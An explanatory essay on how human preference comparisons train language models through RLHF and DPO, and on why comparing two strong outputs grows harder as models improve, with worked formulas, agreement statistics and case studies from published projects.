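# Why it costs people more to compare two strong AI outputs as models improve

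## How people's comparisons train language models

A large language model writes by sampling, so the same prompt usually yields a different output each time. Developers show a person two outputs to one prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more of what people choose. The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The person is the judge ("annotator" or "labeler" in many papers), and the two outputs form a comparison, or pair. People also use comparisons to rank finished models, as on the public website Arena, where users choose between the outputs of two models. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF that Arena's revenue reached a rate of about $100 million a year.

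The method is older than chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. AI systems now do some of the judging. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that it is unknown how this work is divided between people and AI judges for the latest models.

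### One comparison from start to finish

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old man asks for tips on his first ever date, which is the next day. He and the girl will cycle half an hour to the beach. The paper prints two model-written summaries of the post. The first includes his question about what to bring and do, and mentions that he met the girl a few days ago. The second leaves that out but includes the first ever date, the cycling and his nerves.

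A judge on this project decides which of two summaries better conveys a post to someone who will read only the summary. The preferred summary becomes the chosen output and the other the rejected output, and the pair is added to a dataset of about 65,000 such choices. The researchers then train a reward model on the dataset. They take a language model, add a layer that returns a single number so that it can score any summary of any post, and adjust it until chosen outputs tend to score above rejected ones. They use this reward model to train the policy, which is the model they want to improve. The policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable. The changed policy then supplies new pairs for the judges, and the loop can start again.

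Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended this loop from summaries to instructions of all kinds. Their policy began as a model trained to imitate answers written by people. To speed up labelling, they had judges rank four to nine outputs at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

Comparisons have advantages over both scores out of ten and written model answers. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. People can also often recognise good work that they could not write or demonstrate themselves. For example, it is hard to show a simulated robot how to do a backflip, but 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to train one. Demonstrations can also become less useful once a model's outputs are about as good. Touvron,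 Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, a report on Meta's chat models, found that a model trained on handwritten answers often produced outputs competitive with those answers, and concluded that more of the annotation effort could go to comparisons. Lambert describes the core intuition as being that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, but this may not hold when both answers are good.

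### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every output a score, and let $d$ be the score of output A minus the score of output B. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written $\sigma(d)$ below. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. One unit of $d$ corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

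The score difference $d$ can be 0 for two excellent outputs or for two terrible ones, because it measures only the gap between their scores. Its size also depends on how consistently the judges choose. The same two outputs get a large $d$ from careful judges who nearly always agree and a small $d$ from judges who are partly guessing. A small $d$ therefore shows that people split on a pair, but not why they did.

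The model describes people's choices fairly well but not exactly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested a reward model for helpfulness on pairs kept out of training. The reward model's predicted probabilities closely matched how often people chose each output. Christiano and colleagues corrected the model by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer is. With that correction, the predicted probability that a person chooses the better clip never rises above 0.95.

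Training the reward model means minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen output, $y_r$ the rejected output and $D$ the set of labelled pairs. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ under a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability the reward model gives to the judge's actual choice. If the model scores the chosen beach summary 0.5 below the rejected one, that probability is 0.38 and the loss on this pair is 0.97. If training then puts the chosen summary 2 above the rejected one, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

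The policy then trains to maximize the reward minus a penalty:

$$r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, produces output $y$ for prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a reference model, normally the policy before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

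Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the policy that best solves the penalized problem has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. In practice $Z(x)$ is very expensive to estimate, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both outputs answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

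$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols mean the same as before. The policy's own probabilities, relative to the reference model's, now replace the score. Each update makes the chosen output more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the change is larger when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites simpler code and steadier training as the method's practical advantages.

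Neither loss has a term for how difficult the judge found the choice. DPO usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both ratios start at 1 and every pair starts with a predicted probability of 0.50, including pairs the judge found obvious.

### Why the pairs have to be fresh

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of the outputs available at the time. As training moves the policy away from those outputs, the reward model's scores on its new outputs become less reliable. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, some of their agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. Stiennon and colleagues optimized a series of summarization policies increasingly hard against one fixed reward model. Judges liked the summaries more at first, then less, and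 eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes the problem to training pairs drawn from the initial model, whose outputs mostly earn low rewards. The reward model is therefore trained on few examples of the high-reward outputs that a successful policy produces. Developers usually respond with on-policy sampling, in which they draw new pairs from the current version of the model and have people judge them. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new model's outputs. They collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, gathering new ones from the latest model before each round of tuning. Lambert notes that practitioners use "on-policy" loosely, for data from the current family of models and not only from the latest update.

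Bai and colleagues ran the best direct test among these early projects. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons between outputs of their initial model. They trained a second on a dataset of the same size, with a third of the comparisons from the initial model, a third from a version that returned the best of several samples, and a third from policies retrained roughly every week. Judges clearly preferred the second policy. The experiment held the amount of data and the training settings fixed, but it could not control for the judges' work, which the researchers suspected had improved over the project. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe large gains from repeated fresh sampling as widely reported, though because of the cost they had to use a model in place of human judges. Lambert also favours fresh data but concedes that the need for it is not well documented.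 Still, the evidence consistently favours fresh data, and the failures with stale pairs are striking enough that a developer would want a good reason not to collect new comparisons.

### Measuring whether judges agree

For most pairs there is no answer key, so researchers check the judges against one another. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two judges choose the same output. It flatters the judges, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Chance-corrected statistics subtract that luck:

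$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The statistics differ mainly in how they estimate $p_e$. Cohen's kappa estimates it from how often each judge uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha uses much the same idea, expressed in terms of disagreement, and can be used with any number of judges and with missing labels. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as one label becomes dominant (AC2 is a version for ordered labels).

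The choice matters when one label is much more common than the other. For example, two judges might compare 100 pairs in which output A always comes from a new model and output B from an old one, and disagree on 14 of them, seven in each direction.

| | Judges nearly always choose A | Judges choose A half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 85 | 43 |
| Both choose B | 1 | 43 |
| They disagree | 14 | 14 |
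| Raw agreement | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chance agreement (kappa) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Real data can look like the left-hand column. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three people classify 57 clinical trials. On one question, where nearly every trial belonged in the same category, they report raw agreement of 84%, a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. They recommend AC1 as the generally safe choice. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), however, write in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that no statistic is perfect, that kappa and AC1 values can't be compared with each other, and that a study does well to report two statistics.

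For comparisons of outputs, the low kappa on the left is arguably correct. The judges there agree that the new model is usually better, but they hardly agree on which pairs are the exceptions. A reward model would need to learn those exceptions too.

Lopsided labels are often not a problem in practice, because a study can shuffle the order of the outputs and record "left" or "right". Each label then appears about half the time, the agreement statistics have nearly the same value, and kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one. For example, raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of about 0.50. The labels can become lopsided again if judges are also allowed to answer "tie" and most of them do.

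### The trouble with close pairs

After each round of training, judges compare fresh pairs of outputs from a better policy, so more and more pairs contain two good outputs with a small quality gap, meaning a small difference in how good they really are. Bai and colleagues' final reward model picked the output people had chosen in 74% of test pairs from the initial model, but in only 67% of pairs from the retrained policies. A close pair is one on which judges split nearly 50/50 or report little or no preference.

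Three claims about close pairs would together explain why comparing two strong outputs costs people more as models improve. First, judges take longer to choose between close outputs. Second, their choices are noisier, so another judge, or the same judge a week later, is more likely to choose differently. Third, each label improves the model less. The third claim is the least obvious, because comparisons that everyone can call in advance also teach the model little. Christiano and colleagues sent people the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most, expecting to learn more from them, but on some tasks this made the agents perform worse.

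## Four ways two outputs can be too close to call

People can split evenly on a pair because the outputs are equally good, or because one is much better and nobody noticed. Three terms help distinguish these cases. An output's quality level is how good it is by the standard that training should serve. A pair's quality gap is the difference between the two outputs' quality levels. Discriminability is how reliably a given judge, with given time and tools, picks the better output.

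Two excellent outputs can still differ widely in ways a reader cares about, such as conciseness. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of AI-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, using only pairs where both solutions had passed a check for correctness and completeness. To measure padding, they had a language model shorten each solution as much as it could without changing the argument. Solutions by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's were 1.4 times as long, and they were the more concise in nearly every comparison.

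Two poor outputs can also be nearly equal. For *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues had three people re-judge 160 of the pairs that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, and let them also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". Many of the pairs meant to test harmlessness got "both are bad". This was typically because both outputs gave harmful advice, such as how to cheat in an exam, which leaves a judge who has to choose one with very little basis for the choice.

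High quality alone does not make two outputs hard to compare. If comparisons get harder as models improve, it must be because the quality gap between outputs is shrinking or because the remaining differences are getting harder to see.

How easily people can tell two outputs apart depends on the judge and the task as well as on the outputs. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs in two formats at different times, choosing between the outputs in one and rating each output separately from 1 to 5 in the other. A student's two verdicts matched in 60% of cases. In another 28% the student saw a difference in one format but not the other, and in 12% the preference reversed. Most pairs that divided students sharply in one format did not do so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty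 comes more from the task's design than from the individual pairs. That may go too far, because with only two judges per pair, much of the disagreement could be chance.

### The four kinds

In the simplest case, the two outputs are equally good. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and both outputs correctly explain, in different words, that air scatters blue light more than red. The difference in wording doesn't matter by the standard in use, but it might by another. If the user is seven years old, for example, one wording could be clearly better. Exact equality is probably rare, and in practice "equal" means that the gap is too small for anyone to care about.

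In a trade-off, each output is better on a different dimension. For example, two proofs may both be correct, but one is shorter and the other more detailed. Petrov and colleagues point out that an expert may prefer the shorter proof and supply the missing steps, while a novice needs to see them. A judge who doesn't know who will read the proof can see both advantages and still be torn. Reading more carefully won't help, because the judge hasn't been told how to weigh brevity against detail.

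Sometimes each judge finds the choice easy, but the judges want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines pairs of outputs on which people disagreed, drawn from two datasets. One prompt asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and both outputs are competent nonsense verse. One reader immediately prefers the first poem, another prefers the second, and neither is wrong. The researchers listed aesthetic taste as a cause in 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 22% in the other. The most common cause was length, at 38% and 44%. These percentages are rough because the researchers assigned the causes themselves and agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6.

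Trade-offs and divided judges can look alike in the votes, but a trade-off is a conflict within one judge, while divided judges disagree with each other. If experts and novices both compare the short proof with the full one, the votes may split even though each person is certain.

The last kind is a hidden difference, which is real but which the judge cannot see. For example, one of two ten-page proofs might divide by a quantity on page seven that could be zero. The gap is large because that proof fails, but a judge who misses the line can only guess, and may even favour the flawed proof. Petrov and colleagues found that when models fail to solve a problem, they often write proofs that look elegant but are wrong. When the researchers included incorrect solutions in the comparisons, 26 of the 32 quality ratings for the eight less accurate models rose. Hidden differences become a bigger problem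 once outputs exceed the judge's own skill.

### Unlimited time, more judges, an expert

Suppose a judge is stuck on all four of these examples and gets unlimited time. The judge can reread the two explanations of the sky until certain that they don't differ in any important way. With the short and full proofs, the judge can list every omitted step and still have no rule for weighing the omissions. Rereading the poems mostly makes a reader surer of their own taste. Extra time is likely to reveal a right answer only for the flawed proof, and only if the judge knows enough mathematics to recognise the error.

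If a hundred more judges voted, their votes on the equal pair would stay near 50/50. On the trade-off and the poems, the votes would show what share of people favour each output. That is useful to a developer who wants to please most users, but it does not show that anyone was wrong. On the flawed proof, one of the hundred might find the error, but in a simple vote that discovery would count no more than someone else's guess. It would help only if the judges could talk to each other or if enough of them noticed the problem.

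An expert can usually settle the comparison with the flawed proof by pointing to the line that fails, and may also know what the intended reader of the other two proofs needs. But a poetry expert's judgment also reflects personal taste, and no expert can identify a better answer when the two are equally good.

| Kind of close pair | Unlimited time | More judges | An expert's help |
|---|---|---|---|
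| Equal quality: same answer in different words | Confirms a tie | Votes stay near 50/50 | Confirms a tie |
| Trade-off: short proof and fuller proof | Clarifies the choice but does not settle it | Shows how most people weigh it | Settles it if the expert knows the reader |
| Divided judges: two poems | Does not settle it | Measures the split | Does not settle it |
| Hidden difference: one proof has an error | Settles it if the judge has the skill | Settles it if enough judges see the error | Usually settles it |

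A developer who pays for more effort on every close pair will therefore waste much of the money, because equal pairs need a tie label and trade-offs need a clearer instruction. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, which researchers can generally fix, from disagreement caused by people's own beliefs and experiences, which it argues they should record and study.

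Real pairs are often close in more than one of these ways. Yeh and colleagues looked at pairs on which their three judges failed to agree. They attributed 28% of the cases to highly subjective questions and 29% to judges using different criteria. In the largest group, 37%, the judges saw much the same thing but had different thresholds for how much it had to matter before they preferred one output, so one judge called a tie where another didn't.

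### Judging proofs on five dimensions

Petrov and colleagues' study, first published in May 2026, shows several of these patterns in the same set of pairs. Three of the researchers compared pairs of solutions on five dimensions to check an AI judge against people. They later recruited an outside annotator with experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. For each dimension, an annotator could choose either solution or record no preference. The study collected 112 judgements per dimension. Two researchers independently judged 40 of the pairs, and the outside annotator and a researcher both judged another 22.

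The agreement score is 100% when two annotators answer identically, 50% when only one has a preference, and 0% when they choose opposite solutions.

| Dimension | Two researchers | Researcher and outsider | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 57.6% | 59.1% | 58.2% |
| Computational ease | 83.9% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.1% | 81.8% | 80.7% |
| Insightfulness | 87.0% | 81.8% | 85.1% |
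| Elegance | 89.0% | 72.7% | 83.0% |

These scores include agreement by chance. If two annotators answered at random, each recording no preference a fraction $t$ of the time and otherwise choosing either solution equally often, their expected score would be $(1+t^2)/2$, which is 50% with no ties and about 63% if half the answers are ties. So agreement on conciseness was hardly better than chance, while agreement on the other dimensions was well above it. Agreement on elegance drops by 16 points with the outsider, perhaps because colleagues share tastes, but with 22 pairs, a single reversed preference moves the score by 4.5 points.

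When two solutions were similar on a dimension, both annotators often recorded a tie. In one pair, both solutions to a problem about an 11-sided polygon used the same method, but one took 491 words and the other 987. Both annotators called the longer one more verbose and recorded ties on the other four dimensions. Ties are probably undercounted for verbosity, elegance and insight, because the instructions for those dimensions urged annotators to pick a side when the solutions felt equal.

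An annotator can also prefer each output in different respects. Two annotators compared two solutions to a problem about how many rooks fit on a 2025 by 2025 board if no rook may attack four others. Both found the longer solution more verbose, but also more elegant, more insightful and easier to follow. If they had been asked only which solution was better, their answers would not have shown that the shorter one was better in one respect.

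Agreement on conciseness was low even though the models differed a lot in padding. The annotators explained that solutions were often wordy in different ways. In one pair, the first solution gave the same quantity three different names and the second was full of filler sentences, and the annotators disagreed about which was more verbose. They had often tried to estimate how much text could be cut, but found this hard to judge reliably by eye. The researchers' automatic measure also estimates how much text could be cut, and it matched the human verdicts 59.9% of the time, about as often as the humans matched each other.

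The annotators disagreed about which of another two solutions to the rook problem was conceptually harder. One solution relied on formal definitions and a lemma, and the other on a compact but abstract counting argument. The researchers attribute the split to readers' backgrounds. That is plausible, but each person gave only one verdict, so the split could also be chance.

### What a 50/50 vote leaves open

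Suppose 100 people must choose between two outputs, A and B, and 50 choose each. They may all be unsure and would often answer differently next time. Half may firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. Or they may all think the outputs are equal and pick at random because the form has no other option. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that these cases cannot be told apart from anonymous forced choices alone, however many votes there are. Any test that uses only such votes will be wrong at least half the time in one of the cases it is meant to distinguish.

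Asking the same people again reveals whether there are firm camps. Let $m$ be one judge's chance of choosing A minus their chance of choosing B, and let $\mu$ be the average of $m$ over all judges. Two different judges disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$. One judge who answers twice gives two different answers with average probability $(1-\mathbb{E}[m^2])/2$. Subtracting gives

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m^2]-\mu^2}{2} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{2}$$

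If everyone is guessing, the chance that two people disagree and the chance that one person contradicts their own earlier answer are both 0.5, so the difference is 0. If people are split evenly between two firm preferences, two different people still disagree half the time but nobody contradicts themselves, so the difference is 0.5. The calculation assumes that a judge's second answer is independent of the first. Judges who remember their first answer will seem to have firmer preferences than they do.

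A "no preference" option shows how many people see no winner, but some of them may have missed a hidden error. To find a hidden difference, someone has to verify the outputs later, for example by running the code or checking the proof line by line. Rating the outputs on separate dimensions reveals a trade-off when each output scores higher on at least one. If two outputs show no difference on any dimension or after checking, they are probably equal in quality.

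Standard reward models don't recover these distinctions from the votes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small difference between a model's scores for two outputs predicted that people had disagreed about which was better. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' results ranged from 0.40 to 0.49. Even when we know that judges are divided, their votes don't show how strongly each of them prefers an output. If 51 people slightly prefer A and 49 strongly prefer B, the vote favours A although B might do more good overall. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that when people's preferences differ, anonymous choices cannot reveal the average reward.

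Diagnosing a single pair this way takes many judgements. In their main simulation, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary votes per pair, plus up to 64 repeated judgements and 64 votes with a "no preference" option. The datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied have only three to five judges per pair. But the formula for repeated judgements also holds for averages over many pairs. A developer could therefore have judges repeat a few hundred comparisons of one type, such as poems or proofs, and estimate how much of the disagreement on that type comes from consistent differences in what people prefer.

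## Why the quality gap shrinks as a model improves

Two outputs sampled from the same model are two draws from one distribution, so the gap between them depends on how much the model's outputs vary. Suppose the quality levels of the outputs to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. This is a measure of spread: about two thirds of the outputs lie within $s$ of the average. For two random outputs with quality levels $q_1$ and $q_2$, the average gap is

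$$\mathbb{E}\,|q_1-q_2| = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,s$$

This formula does not include average quality, so if every output improves by the same amount, the gaps between outputs stay the same. The table compares three hypothetical models on an arbitrary point scale.

| Model | Average quality | Spread $s$ | Average gap | Pairs less than 5 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 40 | 15 | 17 | 19% |
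| Better model, same spread | 70 | 15 | 17 | 19% |
| Better model, smaller spread | 70 | 5 | 5.6 | 52% |

The factor of 1.13 applies to a bell curve. For other distributions it is never above 1.16, and it can be much lower, for example when nearly all outputs are alike and a few are terrible.

Developers often avoid purely random pairs. Touvron and colleagues took the two outputs from different variants of their model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Any difference in average quality between the two variants adds to the gap. Other developers sample several outputs and pair the best with the worst. With seven samples from a bell curve, those two differ by 2.7$s$ on average. That gap is much wider than for a random pair, but it still shrinks in proportion to $s$.

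### What narrows the spread

Training can raise the average reward of a model's outputs without narrowing their spread. The best penalized policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. If rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, rewards under the new policy follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation and an average that is $s^2/\beta$ higher. In this idealized case, the policy could improve forever and the typical gap between two of its outputs would never shrink. Real prompts differ because there is a limit to how good their answers can get.

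The limit is most obvious on easy prompts. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, two outputs differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$. That is 50% when the model is right half the time, 18% when it is right 90% of the time and 2% when it is right 99% of the time. Touvron and colleagues found a similar pattern in wording when they sampled 25 outputs to each of 10 factual and 10 creative prompts at many temperatures and measured how much the wording overlapped. Over successive rounds of training, the outputs to factual prompts grew more alike even at high temperatures, while outputs to prompts such as "Write a poem" stayed more varied. Easy factual prompts therefore stop producing useful pairs long before creative prompts do.

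Training also removes bad outputs faster than it produces better ones. A model that imitates answers written by people learns from the careless answers too. Touvron and colleagues report that their reward model quickly learned to give such answers low scores, and that the worst outputs gradually disappeared. Removing the worst outputs raises the average quality and narrows the spread.

Best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several outputs, can narrow the gap. Bai and colleagues used it to collect their second batch of comparisons, usually with 16 samples. If a reward model could rank a bell curve of outputs perfectly, the best of 16 would be on average 1.77$s$ better than the average output. Two such winners would differ by only about 0.6$s$, roughly half the usual gap. Real reward models make mistakes, so the narrowing is smaller in practice. But chosen and rejected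 outputs can still improve together, so the loser of a comparison between two winners may be better than most of the outputs that judges preferred a month earlier.

Finally, training can make a model's outputs less diverse. Bai and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning would make their data less diverse, so they had judges compare outputs from several versions of the policy at once. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked this loss through each training stage of two versions of one model, Think and Instruct, on 15 tasks. In the first stage, which taught the models to imitate example outputs, Think lost 62% of the original model's diversity and Instruct lost 38%. The paper links Think's larger loss to the uniform style of the two teacher models that wrote its examples. Instruct then lost more than Think during DPO. Think's final stage of reinforcement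 learning increased the diversity of meaning on most tasks, mainly in code and summarization. So the loss depends on the training data and the order of the stages, and some later training can partly reverse it.

A model that keeps returning the same plan for an essay has fewer chances to produce a much better or much worse one. But similar outputs can still differ in quality, since a single wrong digit can ruin one of two nearly identical calculations.

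Taking the second output from another company's model may help less than one would hope. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sampled 50 outputs from each of 25 models for a set of open-ended prompts. The 50 most similar outputs to a prompt came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinctive answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this research in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found the evidence that models give similar answers weaker than it had seemed. The original study had checked whether outputs to the same prompt were more similar than outputs to unrelated prompts, which is an easy test to pass because any two answers to the same question have something in common. With a stricter test, they still found some excess similarity. Changing the prompt reliably made the outputs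 more diverse, so a developer can get somewhat more varied pairs without retraining the model.

### Anthropic's comparisons in 2022

Bai and colleagues collected their helpfulness data in three stages: 44,000 comparisons between outputs of the initial model, 52,000 from the best-of-$n$ stage, and 22,000 from the retrained policies. Their final reward model, trained on all three, gave progressively higher scores to the outputs of the later stages, but its accuracy on test pairs fell across the stages, from 74% to 70% to 67%.

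If every pair in a stage had the same Bradley-Terry score difference, and the reward model always picked the output people tended to prefer, these accuracies would correspond to differences of 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71. By this rough estimate, the typical difference shrank by about a third. Accuracy dropped even though the researchers had removed the closest pairs by discarding every comparison that judges gave the weakest preference label.

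In a second analysis, the researchers kept only the pairs in which both outputs scored above some threshold. The higher they set the threshold, the less accurate the reward models became. They gave three explanations:

- Telling sophisticated outputs apart may be harder and require a more capable reward model.
- The dataset contains few outputs of very high quality, so reward models have less to learn from.
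- Two high-quality outputs tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to distinguish than a random pair.

Only the last of these is a shrinking gap. Part of that shrinkage comes from the analysis itself, because the threshold removes the lower scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the remaining scores have a standard deviation of 0.60$s$ when the threshold is the average, and 0.45$s$ when it is one standard deviation higher. Accuracy would therefore fall as the threshold rose even if the model had not improved.

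The comparison across the three stages is better evidence, because it uses the outputs judges saw as the policy improved. It also weakens the scarce-data explanation, at least for the first part of the drop. The reward model was trained on more comparisons from the best-of-$n$ stage than from the initial model, yet it was less accurate on the best-of-$n$ comparisons. Scarcity may have contributed to the further fall to 67%, since the last stage had the fewest comparisons. We can't tell from the accuracies how much of the decline came from smaller gaps and how much from differences that had become harder to see. Bai and colleagues concluded that once a policy's score is high enough, more training should bring diminishing returns.

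### Llama 2's comparisons in 2023

Touvron and colleagues at Meta asked judges to choose the better of two outputs and then rate it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". They collected 14 weekly batches, which grew from about 5,600 comparisons in the first to nearly 250,000 in the last. Over the batches, the share of "negligibly better/unsure" ratings rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. The researchers think this happened because each new batch came from better models, so judges were increasingly choosing between two equally good outputs.

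Several other things changed at the same time. New judges joined, and they may have used the labels differently. The average output grew from about 160 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 260. The average example, including the whole conversation before the final outputs, grew from 547 tokens to 1,008, partly because the researchers asked for more conversations with several turns. Differences can be harder to spot in longer texts, so some of the extra "unsure" labels may reflect lower discriminability rather than smaller gaps. The shift towards weak preferences happened even though the researchers also had the judges write harder prompts over time, which should have widened the gaps between outputs.

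Together, the two projects are good evidence that pairs get closer in practice. They used different judges and different measures of closeness, and in both, measured closeness increased over several updates of the model. Neither kept the prompts and judges fixed while the policy changed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### When a model judges its own outputs

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several outputs to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring output (the "chosen" one) over the lowest-scoring (the "rejected" one). The updated model then repeats the process. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of this on Llama3.1-8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected outputs so that the scorer stayed the same throughout. Over the rounds, the gap between the two scores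 shrank ninefold. The model's internal representations of the two outputs, the lists of numbers it computes from the text, also became more similar.

The gap shrank ninefold, but the spread in quality probably narrowed by less. The maximum score is five points, so a weak output can still gain points after a strong one has reached it. The model also uses its own scores to select each pair. If it gets worse at ranking its outputs, the ones it rejects will more often be as good as the ones it chooses, and the gap will shrink even if the outputs vary as much as before. The representations grew more similar, which suggests that the outputs did converge, but doesn't show how much of the ninefold drop came from that convergence.

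Wang and colleagues also tried to prove that convergence stops DPO from learning. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss (the direction and rate at which the loss rises as the parameters change) is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient. The factor $1-\sigma(u)$ lies between 0 and 1 and usually starts at 0.5. The square brackets contain two terms, one that raises the probability of the chosen output and one that lowers the probability of the rejected output. If the outputs are so similar that raising the probability of one raises the other's almost equally, the two terms nearly cancel.

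The theorem puts a limit on what remains. If $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected outputs, then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_c-h_r\|$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Assume that every text corresponds to exactly one representation and the reverse. The probability of a text can then be written as the probability of its representation times a conversion factor, which disappears when one takes the gradient.
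2. Assume that this gradient changes smoothly as the representation changes. Along the straight line from $h_r$ to $h_c$, it can then change by no more than its fastest rate of change, $C$, times the length of the line.
3. A continuous function has a largest value on a closed line segment, so $C$ is finite.

As the distance between the representations goes to zero, so does the bound on the gradient, as long as $C$ does not grow to compensate. The proof shows that $C$ is finite for each pair, but it does not establish a single bound on $C$ for all pairs. The first step is also an idealization, because it applies a conversion formula for continuous quantities to text, which is made of discrete tokens. The representations also come from the network being trained, so the conversion factor could depend on the parameters.

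The theorem is best read as explaining why DPO should learn little from nearly identical outputs. This does no harm when the outputs are paraphrases of equal quality, because there is nothing to learn from comparing them. But if one of two similar proofs contains a false line, their representations might be close even though the quality gap is large, and the update could be small even though the difference matters.

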